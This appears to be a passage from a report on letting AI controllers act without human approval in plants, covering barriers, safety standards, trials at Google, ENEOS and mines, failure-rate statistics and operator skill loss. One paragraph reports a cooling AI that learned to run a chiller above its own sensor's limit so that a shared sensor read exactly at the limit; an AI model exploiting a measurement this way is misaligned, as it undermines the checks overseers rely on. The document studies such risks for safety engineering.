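Some developers now build the choice of automation level into the software. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype for the centres where mine dispatchers manage trucks and shovels. A language model takes a dispatcher's question, passes parts of it to specialised AI agents and combines their answers. The prototype's suggestion and approval settings correspond to advisory and consent-required operation. Under the automatic setting, an agent can take reversible actions from a list people authorised beforehand. The mine can choose a setting for each agent and each type of situation.

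The test took place at a working site of the mining company Eramet between 7 April and 30 June 2026. Staff used the system on 31 days and made several dozen queries, at a total cost of $19.63. Guerin and colleagues describe four queries in detail: a weekly review, a monthly review, a five-week trend and a diagnosis of one machine. Answers took 70 to 130 seconds, which is quick enough for a production review but would use up much of a three-minute countdown on a burst main.

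The prototype showed that dispatchers at a working mine can question such a system and get an answer, with a record of the steps behind it, for less than half a dollar. None of the four queries asked the system to change anything in the mine, so the test did not show whether dispatchers catch bad proposals or whether the automatic setting is safe. The researchers say they have not yet done a controlled evaluation of performance or safety. They have specified a separate layer of health and safety rules to check the agents, but the prototype does not yet enforce it. For now, a dangerous action goes to a person only if the chosen setting requires it, so if somebody wrongly selects "automatic", there is no independent check on the action. The test also put almost no load on reviewers, with one or two queries per active day.

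## Setting limits on a controller that acts alone

When a plant removes human approval, it needs equipment to replace it, including an independent check, which the mining prototype lacks. Engineers usually surround the controller with barriers. They then have to show that the controller's mistakes can't do much harm, which is easier than showing that it never makes mistakes.

### A pump scheduler and its barriers

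Suppose the fully autonomous pump scheduler at the invented water works is a neural network that sets pump speeds every five minutes to save electricity.

Engineers first restrict what the controller can read and change. It reads the tank level, the flow to the town and the price of electricity, and it can set the speeds of three pumps. It has no connection to the chlorine dosing, the alarm limits or its own settings. Because it has so few outputs, engineers can work out the worst command it could send, such as running all three pumps at full speed when the tank is nearly full.

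A controller beside the pumps then limits each command. It refuses speeds outside the pumps' range and takes at least a minute to bring a pump from full speed to a stop, because a sudden change would send a pressure surge down the main. It also limits the number of starts per hour, because a motor that starts every few minutes overheats, and limits on single commands would not prevent this.

Before it carries out a command, the local controller checks how the command would affect the tank's level. The check should use simple arithmetic, not the network's predictions, and preferably a second sensor for the level. It also needs a margin, because the level keeps rising after the pumps are told to stop. Suppose full pumping raises the level by 2 cm a minute, and the level must not pass 4.90 m. If the check runs only when a new command arrives, every five minutes, the level can rise 10 cm between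 checks and another 1 cm while the pumps slow down. With 5 cm for sensor error, the check has to stop the pumps at 4.74 m. If it runs every second, it can stop them at 4.84 m, so the works can use another 10 cm of the tank.

If a command fails the check or doesn't arrive on time, a simpler fallback controller takes over. It might start a pump when the level falls to 3 m and stop it at 4.5 m. This rule wastes some electricity, but engineers understand it completely. The fallback should start from the pumps' current speeds. Only a person should be able to switch the main controller back on. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate all night without anyone learning of the fault.

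The last barrier is the safety system. When the level reaches 4.90 m, a float switch cuts power to the pumps through its own wiring, whichever controller is running. Nobody can change the switch's setting from the network's computer.

Some evidence suggests that correcting a controller's commands works better than training it to avoid bad ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, describes a cooling controller whose designers corrected its actions after it had chosen them. This reduced breaches of the temperature limits far more than penalties during training did, and still saved a lot of power. The controller had also started by imitating existing control, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

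### What the standards require of the safety system

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. IEC 61511, published as IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), applies it to the process industry and covers a safety system from specification to operation. Engineers use the hazard study to define each safety function, such as "cut power to the pumps at 4.90 m", and decide how much it has to reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that have to act no more than about once a year, each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists these ranges:

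| SIL | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The probability depends on testing as well as on the equipment. A float switch can jam without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. If it jams at a rate of λ per year and the works tests it every T years, its average probability of failing when needed is roughly

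λ × T / 2

because a jam lasts, on average, half the interval between tests. A switch that jams once in a hundred years has a probability of 0.005 with yearly tests, which is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every five years, the figure is 0.025, which is only SIL 1. The number alone doesn't earn the rating. As Britain's safety regulator, HSE, explains, IEC 61508 also sets requirements for backup components, fault detection and the way engineers develop software.

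IEC 61511 also requires engineers to consider how separate the safety system is from normal control, including its sensors, logic, wiring and the valves or breakers that carry out its actions. According to the 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from a British industry group, separation stops a fault in normal control from disabling the safety system, helps protect it from cyberattack and makes it easier to assess. It also lets engineers change normal control, which they do far more often, without touching the safety system.

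### How the standards treat AI

The main guidance on AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety functions. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, and level B covers AI tools that engineers use to develop one. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that is kept separate from the safety function so that it cannot affect it.

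The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods exist yet for class III. Deep neural networks usually belong in class II or III.

At level D, plants can use any class with ordinary risk reduction methods, even a model that keeps learning in service. At levels A to C, the scheme covers only models that have finished learning, and it offers no route for class III. A separate safety system is not enough to put a controller at level D, though the looser rules there make that classification attractive. TR 5469's examples of level C include AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The pump scheduler could easily do that by filling the tank too close to the float switch.

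People can easily disagree about this boundary. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI that forecasts how leaking hydrogen would spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper puts the AI at level D because conventional equipment controls the shutdown. But the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, which sounds like level C, and the AI reads the same sensors as the shutdown system.

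TR 5469 describes both the conventional fallback and the limits placed around the pump scheduler. It warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI merely follows the limiter and adds nothing, and that limits on individual outputs rarely suit a plant that responds slowly, as the tank does. Engineers also have to show that the fallback can bring the plant to a safe state from any condition the AI might leave it in.

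Formal requirements are still being prepared. According to DIN, the German standards body, part 1 of the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers AI within safety functions, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. The pump scheduler belongs in the last group. Comments on part 3, a set of examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

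The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508. The draft on BSI's website covers class I directly, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. IEC says the change to part 1 clarifies the scope and refers readers to outside guidance, so the new edition alone will probably not settle how to approve a neural network.

### Google's data-centre cooling

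Google's cooling system is a well-documented case of software that moved from advice to direct control. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. Google (2016) trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors to recommend settings for this equipment. One group of networks predicted energy use, and two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the software could avoid recommending settings that would break operating limits. At a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy use by 40%.

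The saving for the whole building was much smaller. Google reported a 15% cut in overhead, the electricity that goes to anything other than computing. If a data centre's overhead is 12% of what its computers use, that cut saves about 1.6% of the building's electricity (0.12 × 0.15 / 1.12).

Operators learned from the advice, for instance, that spreading the cooling over more machines could be better. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. This is a good reason to automate a function even when people have plenty of time to approve each step.

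By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, it sends a snapshot of the sensor readings to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict the effects of different combinations of settings. The software discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain and those that would break the operators' safety limits. It then chooses the remaining combination that should use the least energy.

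The data centre's local control system checks the AI's chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If someone enters a wrong limit in the cloud, the local check can still catch the error. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the cooling from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

Direct control improved efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. It didn't necessarily work less well than advice, because the 40% is a reduction in cooling energy, whereas the 30% compares the energy needed per unit of cooling with past performance. Google also kept the direct controller within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local check rejected an action or how often the AI had to hand over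 control, the figures an engineer copying the design would most need.

### The later trials in two buildings

A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives more of this detail for an adapted version of the method, tested on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and conventional rules. The researchers excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The cooling systems used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than a comparison with past years, because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season.

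The AI used 50 sensor readings to choose 12 settings. It had to respect 59 limits on its commands, which software could enforce exactly, and 24 limits on later readings such as water temperature, which could only be predicted. Ten networks made each prediction, and the software added a measure of their disagreement before comparing the result with the limit. For example, if the limit was 45°F and the networks predicted 44°F on average with a standard deviation of 1.5°F, the software would count this as 45.5°F and reject the command. This helps only when the networks disagree, and TR 5469 warns that in unfamiliar conditions a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

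The building managers had never had to write limits so precisely, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted command. Control then returned to the conventional rules, and staff at Trane, the building-controls company, had to switch the AI back on by hand. This fallback worked because the rules could run the building indefinitely. Operators of a plant without such a fallback would need to test its limits for conflicts much more thoroughly before handing over control.

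Luo and colleagues also found that their early networks failed to capture the effects of the AI's own commands. The conventional rules had nearly always used the same settings, so the old data contained little information about others. The networks still predicted the plant's behaviour well but were of little use for choosing commands. The team exposed the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. Anyone running a controller silently before giving it authority should do the same, because predictions that are accurate under the old controller may fail under the new one.

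Later reviewers have been cautious about these results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as live experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save. In one of the buildings, the AI kept later readings within the safety limits about as often as the conventional rules did. That is reassuring for a cooling system, where managers tolerated small breaches, but it is weak evidence about rare and dangerous failures.

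### Can the safety claim rest on other systems?

Bye argues for confining a learned controller and basing the safety claim on conventional equipment. The argument follows the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Confinement and testing answer the first two, and the backup safety system limits the consequences. The same reasoning would apply to a learned controller in an industrial process, such as the one at the ENEOS chemical plant in Japan.

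The AI's failure rate still matters because it determines how often the safety system has to act. For a controller outside the safety system, HSE lets a plant claim a rate no lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. If the pump scheduler achieves that and the float switch fails with probability 0.005, the tank overflows about once in 2,300 years. If the scheduler instead failed every month, the tank would overflow within a month of the switch jamming, so overflows would be about as frequent as jams, which happen once in 100 years. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on how often the AI fails, though it can be much looser than if the AI were the only protection. They can start estimating the failure rate by counting how often the local check and the safety system act.

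Bye also asks whether there may be hidden links between systems, or common causes of failure that nobody has considered. A shared sensor is the most obvious candidate. In the cooling trials, the water had to stay at or below 45°F according to a main sensor, which read 2°F lower than the chillers' own sensors. The AI learned to set a chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read exactly 45°F. That was fine if the main sensor was right, but if it was reading 2°F too low, the water was too warm, and a check that used the same sensor would have approved every command. Such an error is more likely to matter with an optimiser, which tends to run the plant right at the limit.

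A safety system can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of the controller's failures also disable it. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once every 2,000 years. If 5% of the controller's failures come from a sensor fault that also disables the safety system, those alone cause harm once every 200 years. Giving the safety system a separate sensor would then help much more than making its other parts more reliable.

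People and tools can also link the normal control system to the safety system. The 61508 Association found it increasingly common for the two to share a network, and sometimes a single engineering workstation. The same person may then maintain both systems and make the same mistake in each. An AI coding tool that helps write both programs could also introduce the same mistake into each.

AI can affect safety even when it is outside the control loop and sends no commands. Bye points out that maintenance can introduce faults that stay hidden until the plant needs the equipment. If the works followed a maintenance model's recommendation to test the float switch every two years instead of every year, the switch's probability of failure would double.

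A safety system also protects only against the harms it can detect. The float switch prevents an overflow but does nothing if the scheduler lets the tank run empty, so the works also needs a safety function that responds to a low tank level. Slow harms, such as weeks of slight underdosing, may never reach a shutdown limit.

Confinement is a good basis for using AI in functions like pump scheduling, but only after engineers have traced these links for the particular plant. Bye concludes that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight. For a controller that acts every five minutes, oversight can mean that people set the limits, investigate each time a barrier activates, and can switch the controller off, since they can't approve each command.

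### The Boeing 737 MAX

A controller can defeat its backup without using AI. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed fixed rules and had few inputs and a single output. It contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

MCAS was active during manual flight with the flaps up. If the nose seemed too high relative to the oncoming air, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false high reading.

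Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half of the available nose-down travel, over roughly ten seconds. The design limited the size and speed of each command but not the total movement. When the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control columns, MCAS reset. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times on the Indonesian flight.

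Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, and certification guidance let it assume that they would respond within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement without the other alarms a failed sensor would cause. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash.

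The failed sensor caused both the wrong commands and the confusing alarms, so it disabled the backup as well as the controller. A plant has the same weakness if one faulty meter can make a controller close a valve and also flood the operator's screen with alarms. Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

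### Language-model agents as controllers

Official advice is against using language models for safety decisions. A language-model agent could replace the neural network in the pump scheduler without making any such decisions, as long as the scheduler's barriers work. The objections to these models are that they invent outputs, respond slowly and fail at unknown rates, and the barriers protect against some of these problems better than others.

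Bye notes that engineers can, to some extent, check that an ordinary machine-learning controller gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model can invent things. The local controller would reject a command to start pump 7 at a works with three pumps. It would probably accept an order to stop pump 2 based on an invented maintenance notice, as long as the tank stayed within its limits. In pump scheduling, this kind of error wastes electricity. It would be more serious in chlorine dosing, because a dose within the permitted range can still be wrong for that day's water.

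Delay limits which functions a controller can perform. The mining prototype takes 70 to 130 seconds to answer, which would be too slow for the cooling in the two buildings, where the controller had to decide within a minute, but fast enough for an hourly pump schedule. A single model with a short task should be quicker than several agents working together, but engineers have to design for the longest delay, including one caused by a lost connection. If the answer is late, the fallback controller can run the pumps.

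The unknown failure rate is the hardest of these problems. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million decisions needs about three million trials without a failure. At 100 seconds each, these would take nine and a half years one after another, or five weeks on a hundred copies of the model. At the mining system's cost of under half a dollar a query, they would cost less than $1.5 million. The pump scheduler's requirement is looser because it has a safety system behind it. If it makes one decision an hour, showing a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours at the same confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure.

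Many developers could run 300,000 trials, but it is much harder to create 300,000 cases that resemble what the plant will face, including faults nobody has seen yet. Changing the model's version, instructions or tools weakens the evidence from earlier trials. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could support a safety analysis, but an unsafe-action rate from a general test doesn't give the rate at a particular water works.

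A language model is also of little use for choosing pump speeds, since the inputs are numbers and the goal is a formula. It could be more useful for reading text that a numerical controller can't, such as a notice that a festival will raise demand on Saturday. The model could turn the notice into a demand forecast. The local controller would accept the forecast only within a set range, and the numerical controller would use it to plan the pumping.

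## The evidence needed to raise or lower a level

Barriers limit the harm a controller can do, but managers still have to decide when to let it act without approval and when to withdraw that permission. They often grant permission because it is convenient, which doesn't show that it is safe. Google, for example, let its cooling software act on its own after operators found its advice too laborious to carry out by hand.

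### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose two ratings for each AI system at ExxonMobil, where they work. The capability rating covers what the system can do, from C1, for a model that only returns results when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. It sets a ceiling on the permission rating, which covers what the system is allowed to do and runs from A1 to A5. Reviewers lower the permission rating until they find the risk acceptable. If they still object at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

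ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level of automation below the highest they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. It could do this alone, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The other searches about 20,000 field reports a year to advise engineers on oil and gas wells. It stays advisory because nobody can check its conclusions against an outside record, and installing a part of the wrong size in a well can't be undone.

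The company can later raise or lower the permission without assessing the capability again. But Zheng and colleagues leave acceptable risk to the company's existing questionnaires, so a plant still has to decide what evidence is enough. Their level A3 covers both actions that a person approves and reversible actions that nobody approves, so a plant that used these ratings would have to record separately which it meant.

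Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, would build permission to act into the software. One component proposes an action, another authorises it, and a checkpoint blocks any action without valid authorisation. Managers could then lower the level of automation by withdrawing authorisations, regardless of the agent's capabilities. The design is untested, and it requires every autonomous action to be reversible. That requirement may suit office software, but a water works can't recover chlorine already released into the main.

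### What to show before moving up

Suppose the hypothetical water works wants to move dosing corrections from consent-required operation to operation by exception. It required consent because a drifting analyser could cause a wrong correction, but it has since fitted a second analyser. Five kinds of evidence would support the move.

| Evidence | Test | Result that should stop the move |
|---|---|---|
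| Performance in silent running | Engineers review a year of recommendations, covering every season | A harmful dose, or a disagreement with operators that nobody can explain |
| Behaviour in rare faults | Engineers simulate each fault in the hazard study, alone and in combination | A harmful dose that the barriers would let through |
| Working limits | Engineers send the local controller doses just inside and just outside each limit | It accepts a dose outside a limit |
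| Working fallback | Engineers disconnect the software at low, normal and high flow | The dose leaves its safe range during the changeover |
| Operators who can take over | Every shift does a takeover drill | A shift can't correct the dose in the time available |

A good record under consent can make the software look safer than it is. Suppose it proposed 240 doses in a year and operators rightly rejected four. No harmful dose reached the town, but the works should still count those four as failures, because under operation by exception they would have gone ahead unless somebody cancelled them in time.

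### The rule of three

Even a perfect record leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If each decision has a probability p of being harmful, and the decisions are independent, the chance of n harmless decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

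| Upper bound on harmful decisions | Clean decisions needed | Time at one decision every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3½ months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 3 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | Over 28 years |

A single harmful decision during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the works would need 4,700 decisions instead of 3,000 to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

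A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so even a bound of 1 harmful decision in 1,000 would allow about 105 a year. If a trial has no harmful decisions, we can be 95% confident that the average time between them is at least a third of the trial's length. Ten days without a harmful decision are therefore still consistent with one every three or four days on average. Making decisions more often doesn't raise this minimum, because it depends only on the trial's length.

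Functions that seldom act provide too few cases to establish a low error rate. The dosing software recommended 60 changes in three months of silent running. Even if all 60 had been right, the upper bound on its error rate would be 5%.

### Why changing conditions weaken the bound

The calculation assumes independent decisions and a future that resembles the trial. Neither is a safe assumption in a plant.

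Decisions five minutes apart use nearly the same readings. If an analyser has drifted, all 288 decisions in a day may be wrong for the same reason. If each day therefore counts as one trial, ten days without an error give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 26%, not the 1 in 1,000 found by treating every decision as independent.

The trial may also miss important conditions. If storms muddy the river on one day in a hundred, a 30-day trial has a 74% chance of including no such day, in which case its bound doesn't apply to storms. Reviewers can also miss harmful decisions, and if they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

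*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". It adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

The rule of three doesn't contradict them, because it gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for decisions like those in the trial. A nuclear safety case needs a failure probability for everything the component may meet in service. Little appears to have changed by late 2026, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still a draft in October.

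### What simulation and independent protection add

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant could run through 3 million decisions in about ten days. The resulting bound would apply only to the simulated plant, with the mix of weather and faults that its engineers programmed.

Simulation is more useful for testing one known fault at a time. Suppose a dosing analyser sticks twice in ten years, and the software handles 300 varied simulations of a stuck analyser without a harmful dose. The rule of three puts its failure rate on that fault below 1%. At 0.2 faults a year, that means fewer than 0.002 harmful doses a year from stuck analysers, or less than one every 500 years. The real plant would take 1,500 years to produce as many cases. The estimate leaves out faults nobody thought to simulate. It may also be too low if the software was trained on the same simulator, because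 it could have learned the simulator's mistakes. Replaying real incidents, or using a simulator built by another team, is a better test.

Independent protection reduces how much engineers have to prove about the controller. If the target is one harmful outcome per million decisions and the controller has no backup, the trial takes over 28 years. With a safety system that fails one time in 200, engineers need to show only that the controller makes no more than one dangerous error per 5,000 decisions. That takes 15,000 decisions without such an error, or 52 days. The shorter trial is valid only if the safety system is independent of the controller. The regulators also suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI.

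### A chemical column at ENEOS Materials

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through many of these steps. Nearly everything known about it comes from its owner, ENEOS Materials, and the supplier, Yokogawa. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional automatic control couldn't do both, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

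Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a talk about the project that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura gave at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. The companies built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. If engineers couldn't explain the model's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months the AI only advised, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. It then took direct control within fixed limits, while the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active and operators could switch it off.

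The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura says that nobody had to take over and that no product missed its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

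The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS announced that the plant had formally adopted the system (Yokogawa, 2023). By the companies' own account, the system kept control stable through temperature changes of about 40°C and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40%. That figure doesn't cover the whole plant's steam consumption. It compares the AI with earlier manual control, which is weaker evidence than the alternating-day comparison in the trials of AI cooling in two buildings.

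Sakura also says the AI has now run for more than four years without any problem caused by the model. If so, by the rule of three, such problems could still occur as often as about once every 16 months. Based on the 35-day trial alone, they could have occurred as often as once every 12 days. A staff member put the model's reliability at 100%, but no operating record can prove that.

The whole record may not belong to one model. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In a later account, Yokogawa says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. If the model changed then, the 35 days are evidence about the earlier version.

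The fallback needs more scrutiny than it gets in these accounts. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves that used to mean adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. Operators have had little reason to practise this during four years of automatic control.

Yokogawa has since taken the method further. In October 2025 it announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, after a three-phase introduction (Yokogawa, 2025). It reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, but these were the vendor's initial results and the detailed evaluation was still under way. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). This makes such a controller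 easier to buy, but a plant that switches it on still needs evidence from its own process.

### Events that should lower a level

An automated system should lose permission to act alone when the evidence for that permission no longer applies. A plant can list in advance the events that would end the permission, so that nobody has to argue for a lower level during a problem.

| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to show before restoring the level |
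|---|---|---|
| New, moved or recalibrated sensor | The model learned from the old sensor's readings | Silent running with the new sensor |
| Drift | The plant no longer behaves as it did in the training data | The cause, and good results on recent data |
| New model version | The record belongs to the old version | Simulated faults and silent running again |
| Changed equipment or raw material | The same action may have a different effect | Tests across the new operating range |
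| More frequent interventions by the limits or fallback | The controller is making more bad decisions, or a barrier is faulty | The cause and a repair |
| Barrier out of service | The safety argument relied on it | A successful test of the repaired barrier |
| Failed takeover drill | Operators may not be able to correct the controller | A successful repeat of the drill |

The regulators distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the readings stop resembling the training data, for instance because the waterworks has started taking water from another river. In model drift, the relationships the model learned have changed, for instance because ageing pipes now use up more chlorine, though the readings may look normal. Comparing new readings with old ones can reveal data drift, but detecting model drift requires comparing predictions with results. Retraining may correct either kind, but the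 new version can have new faults.

Some triggers for lowering a level need a numerical threshold. Suppose the local controller rejects an average of one of the software's doses a month, at random. Three rejections in the same week would then happen by chance only about once in ten years, so it would be reasonable to require consent again after three. A threshold of one rejection would lower the level about once a month, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

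Lowering a level can be dangerous. The controller that isolates a chlorine leak has to act within a minute, so if it becomes suspect, requiring an operator's consent would leave the works with no effective protection. The works should instead switch to a simpler automatic device or close the chlorine container until the controller is repaired. For slower functions, any operator on shift should be able to lower the level at once. Raising it again should require a named manager's approval and the evidence in the table.

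### The Washington Metro

In June 2009 a Washington Metro Red Line train hit the train ahead, killing nine people, including the operator of the following train. A faulty track circuit had stopped detecting the train in front. Metro then switched off automatic train operation, which accelerates, brakes and stops trains at stations. Investigators later found that this system was not at fault, but Metro left it off while dealing with other safety problems, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*. Switching it off was a reasonable precaution while the cause was unknown, but it couldn't fix the faulty train detection.

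Restoring automatic operation took much longer than withdrawing it. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which regulates the system, had to agree before trains could carry passengers in automatic mode, and its review lasted nearly five years. According to WMSC (2025), Metro had to identify the hazards, assess how likely and severe each one was, and show that it had reduced them. Train operators had to qualify for automatic mode and remain on board. On 9 December 2024 the commission approved automatic operation on the Red Line only, and service began six days later.

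Despite the preparations, Red Line trains had overrun their stopping points at stations 133 times by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Metro traced some of the overruns to two buttons in the cab and changed the operators' instructions and training. It later found that some trains were falsely detecting the markers that indicate where to stop. Overruns fell from 84 in the first month to 13 in the three weeks before 5 April, according to WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a paper for Metro's board.

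Metro pointed out that 99.97% of 674,249 automatic stops had been accurate and that, as far as it knew, no comparable railway counted overruns as safety events. The commission regarded them as a safety risk. The two should have agreed before the trial on whether overruns counted as failures, because that definition can determine whether the same record looks like a success or a warning.

The board paper also shows how little a short trial can reveal. Metro evaluated just over 1,300 station stops before asking to extend automatic operation to the Green Line. At the Red Line's average of one overrun in about 3,200 stops, a test of that size has roughly a two in three chance of finding none. Metro also reported no red-signal overruns, which are much more dangerous, on the Red Line since the restart, against three on the manually driven lines. But the Red Line made only about a sixth of Metro's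 stops, so it would probably have had none even at the manually driven lines' rate.

The commission declined to approve the Green Line in time for the planned start on 13 April. It approved the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, and they had 25 station overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten, as WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reports. The remaining lines began automatic operation on 15 June, which Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) calls the first full return since 2009.

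Metro still lowers the level of automation when conditions change. Operators drive by hand in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when people are working on the line, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. The commission checks that they do, and its inspectors played back an hour of radio traffic after a faulty track circuit forced trains to share a track in August 2025, according to WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

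## How operators lose the ability to take over

The operators at ENEOS get little practice at the job their automation does, unlike Washington's train operators, who still drive by hand at times. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such operators would struggle to take over, and researchers have since tested parts of her argument on students, pilots, doctors and reactor crews. The evidence that unused skills fade is fairly strong. It is much less certain that more automation makes a trained crew worse at handling a failure on the same shift, and two groups of researchers have argued about it for years.

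### Skill, knowledge and awareness

Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner tends to make the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that the finer parts of this skill, such as judging how far to move a valve and when, are especially likely to fade without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may therefore control it like a beginner.

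Suppose the level controller on a water tank fails and an operator has to work the inlet valve by hand. An operator who does this regularly knows roughly how far to open it. One who is out of practice opens it too far, waits for the level to respond, closes it too far and waits again. These swings make the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't tell whether the fault or the last correction is moving the level. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong with the process, so it calls for more skill than normal operation.

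Operators also lose knowledge of how the process behaves, which they need to work out a response to a fault that no procedure covers. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge compared an operator's unused knowledge to a school subject that someone never thought about again after passing the exam. She also argued that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so they retain little from a classroom course without practical exercises.

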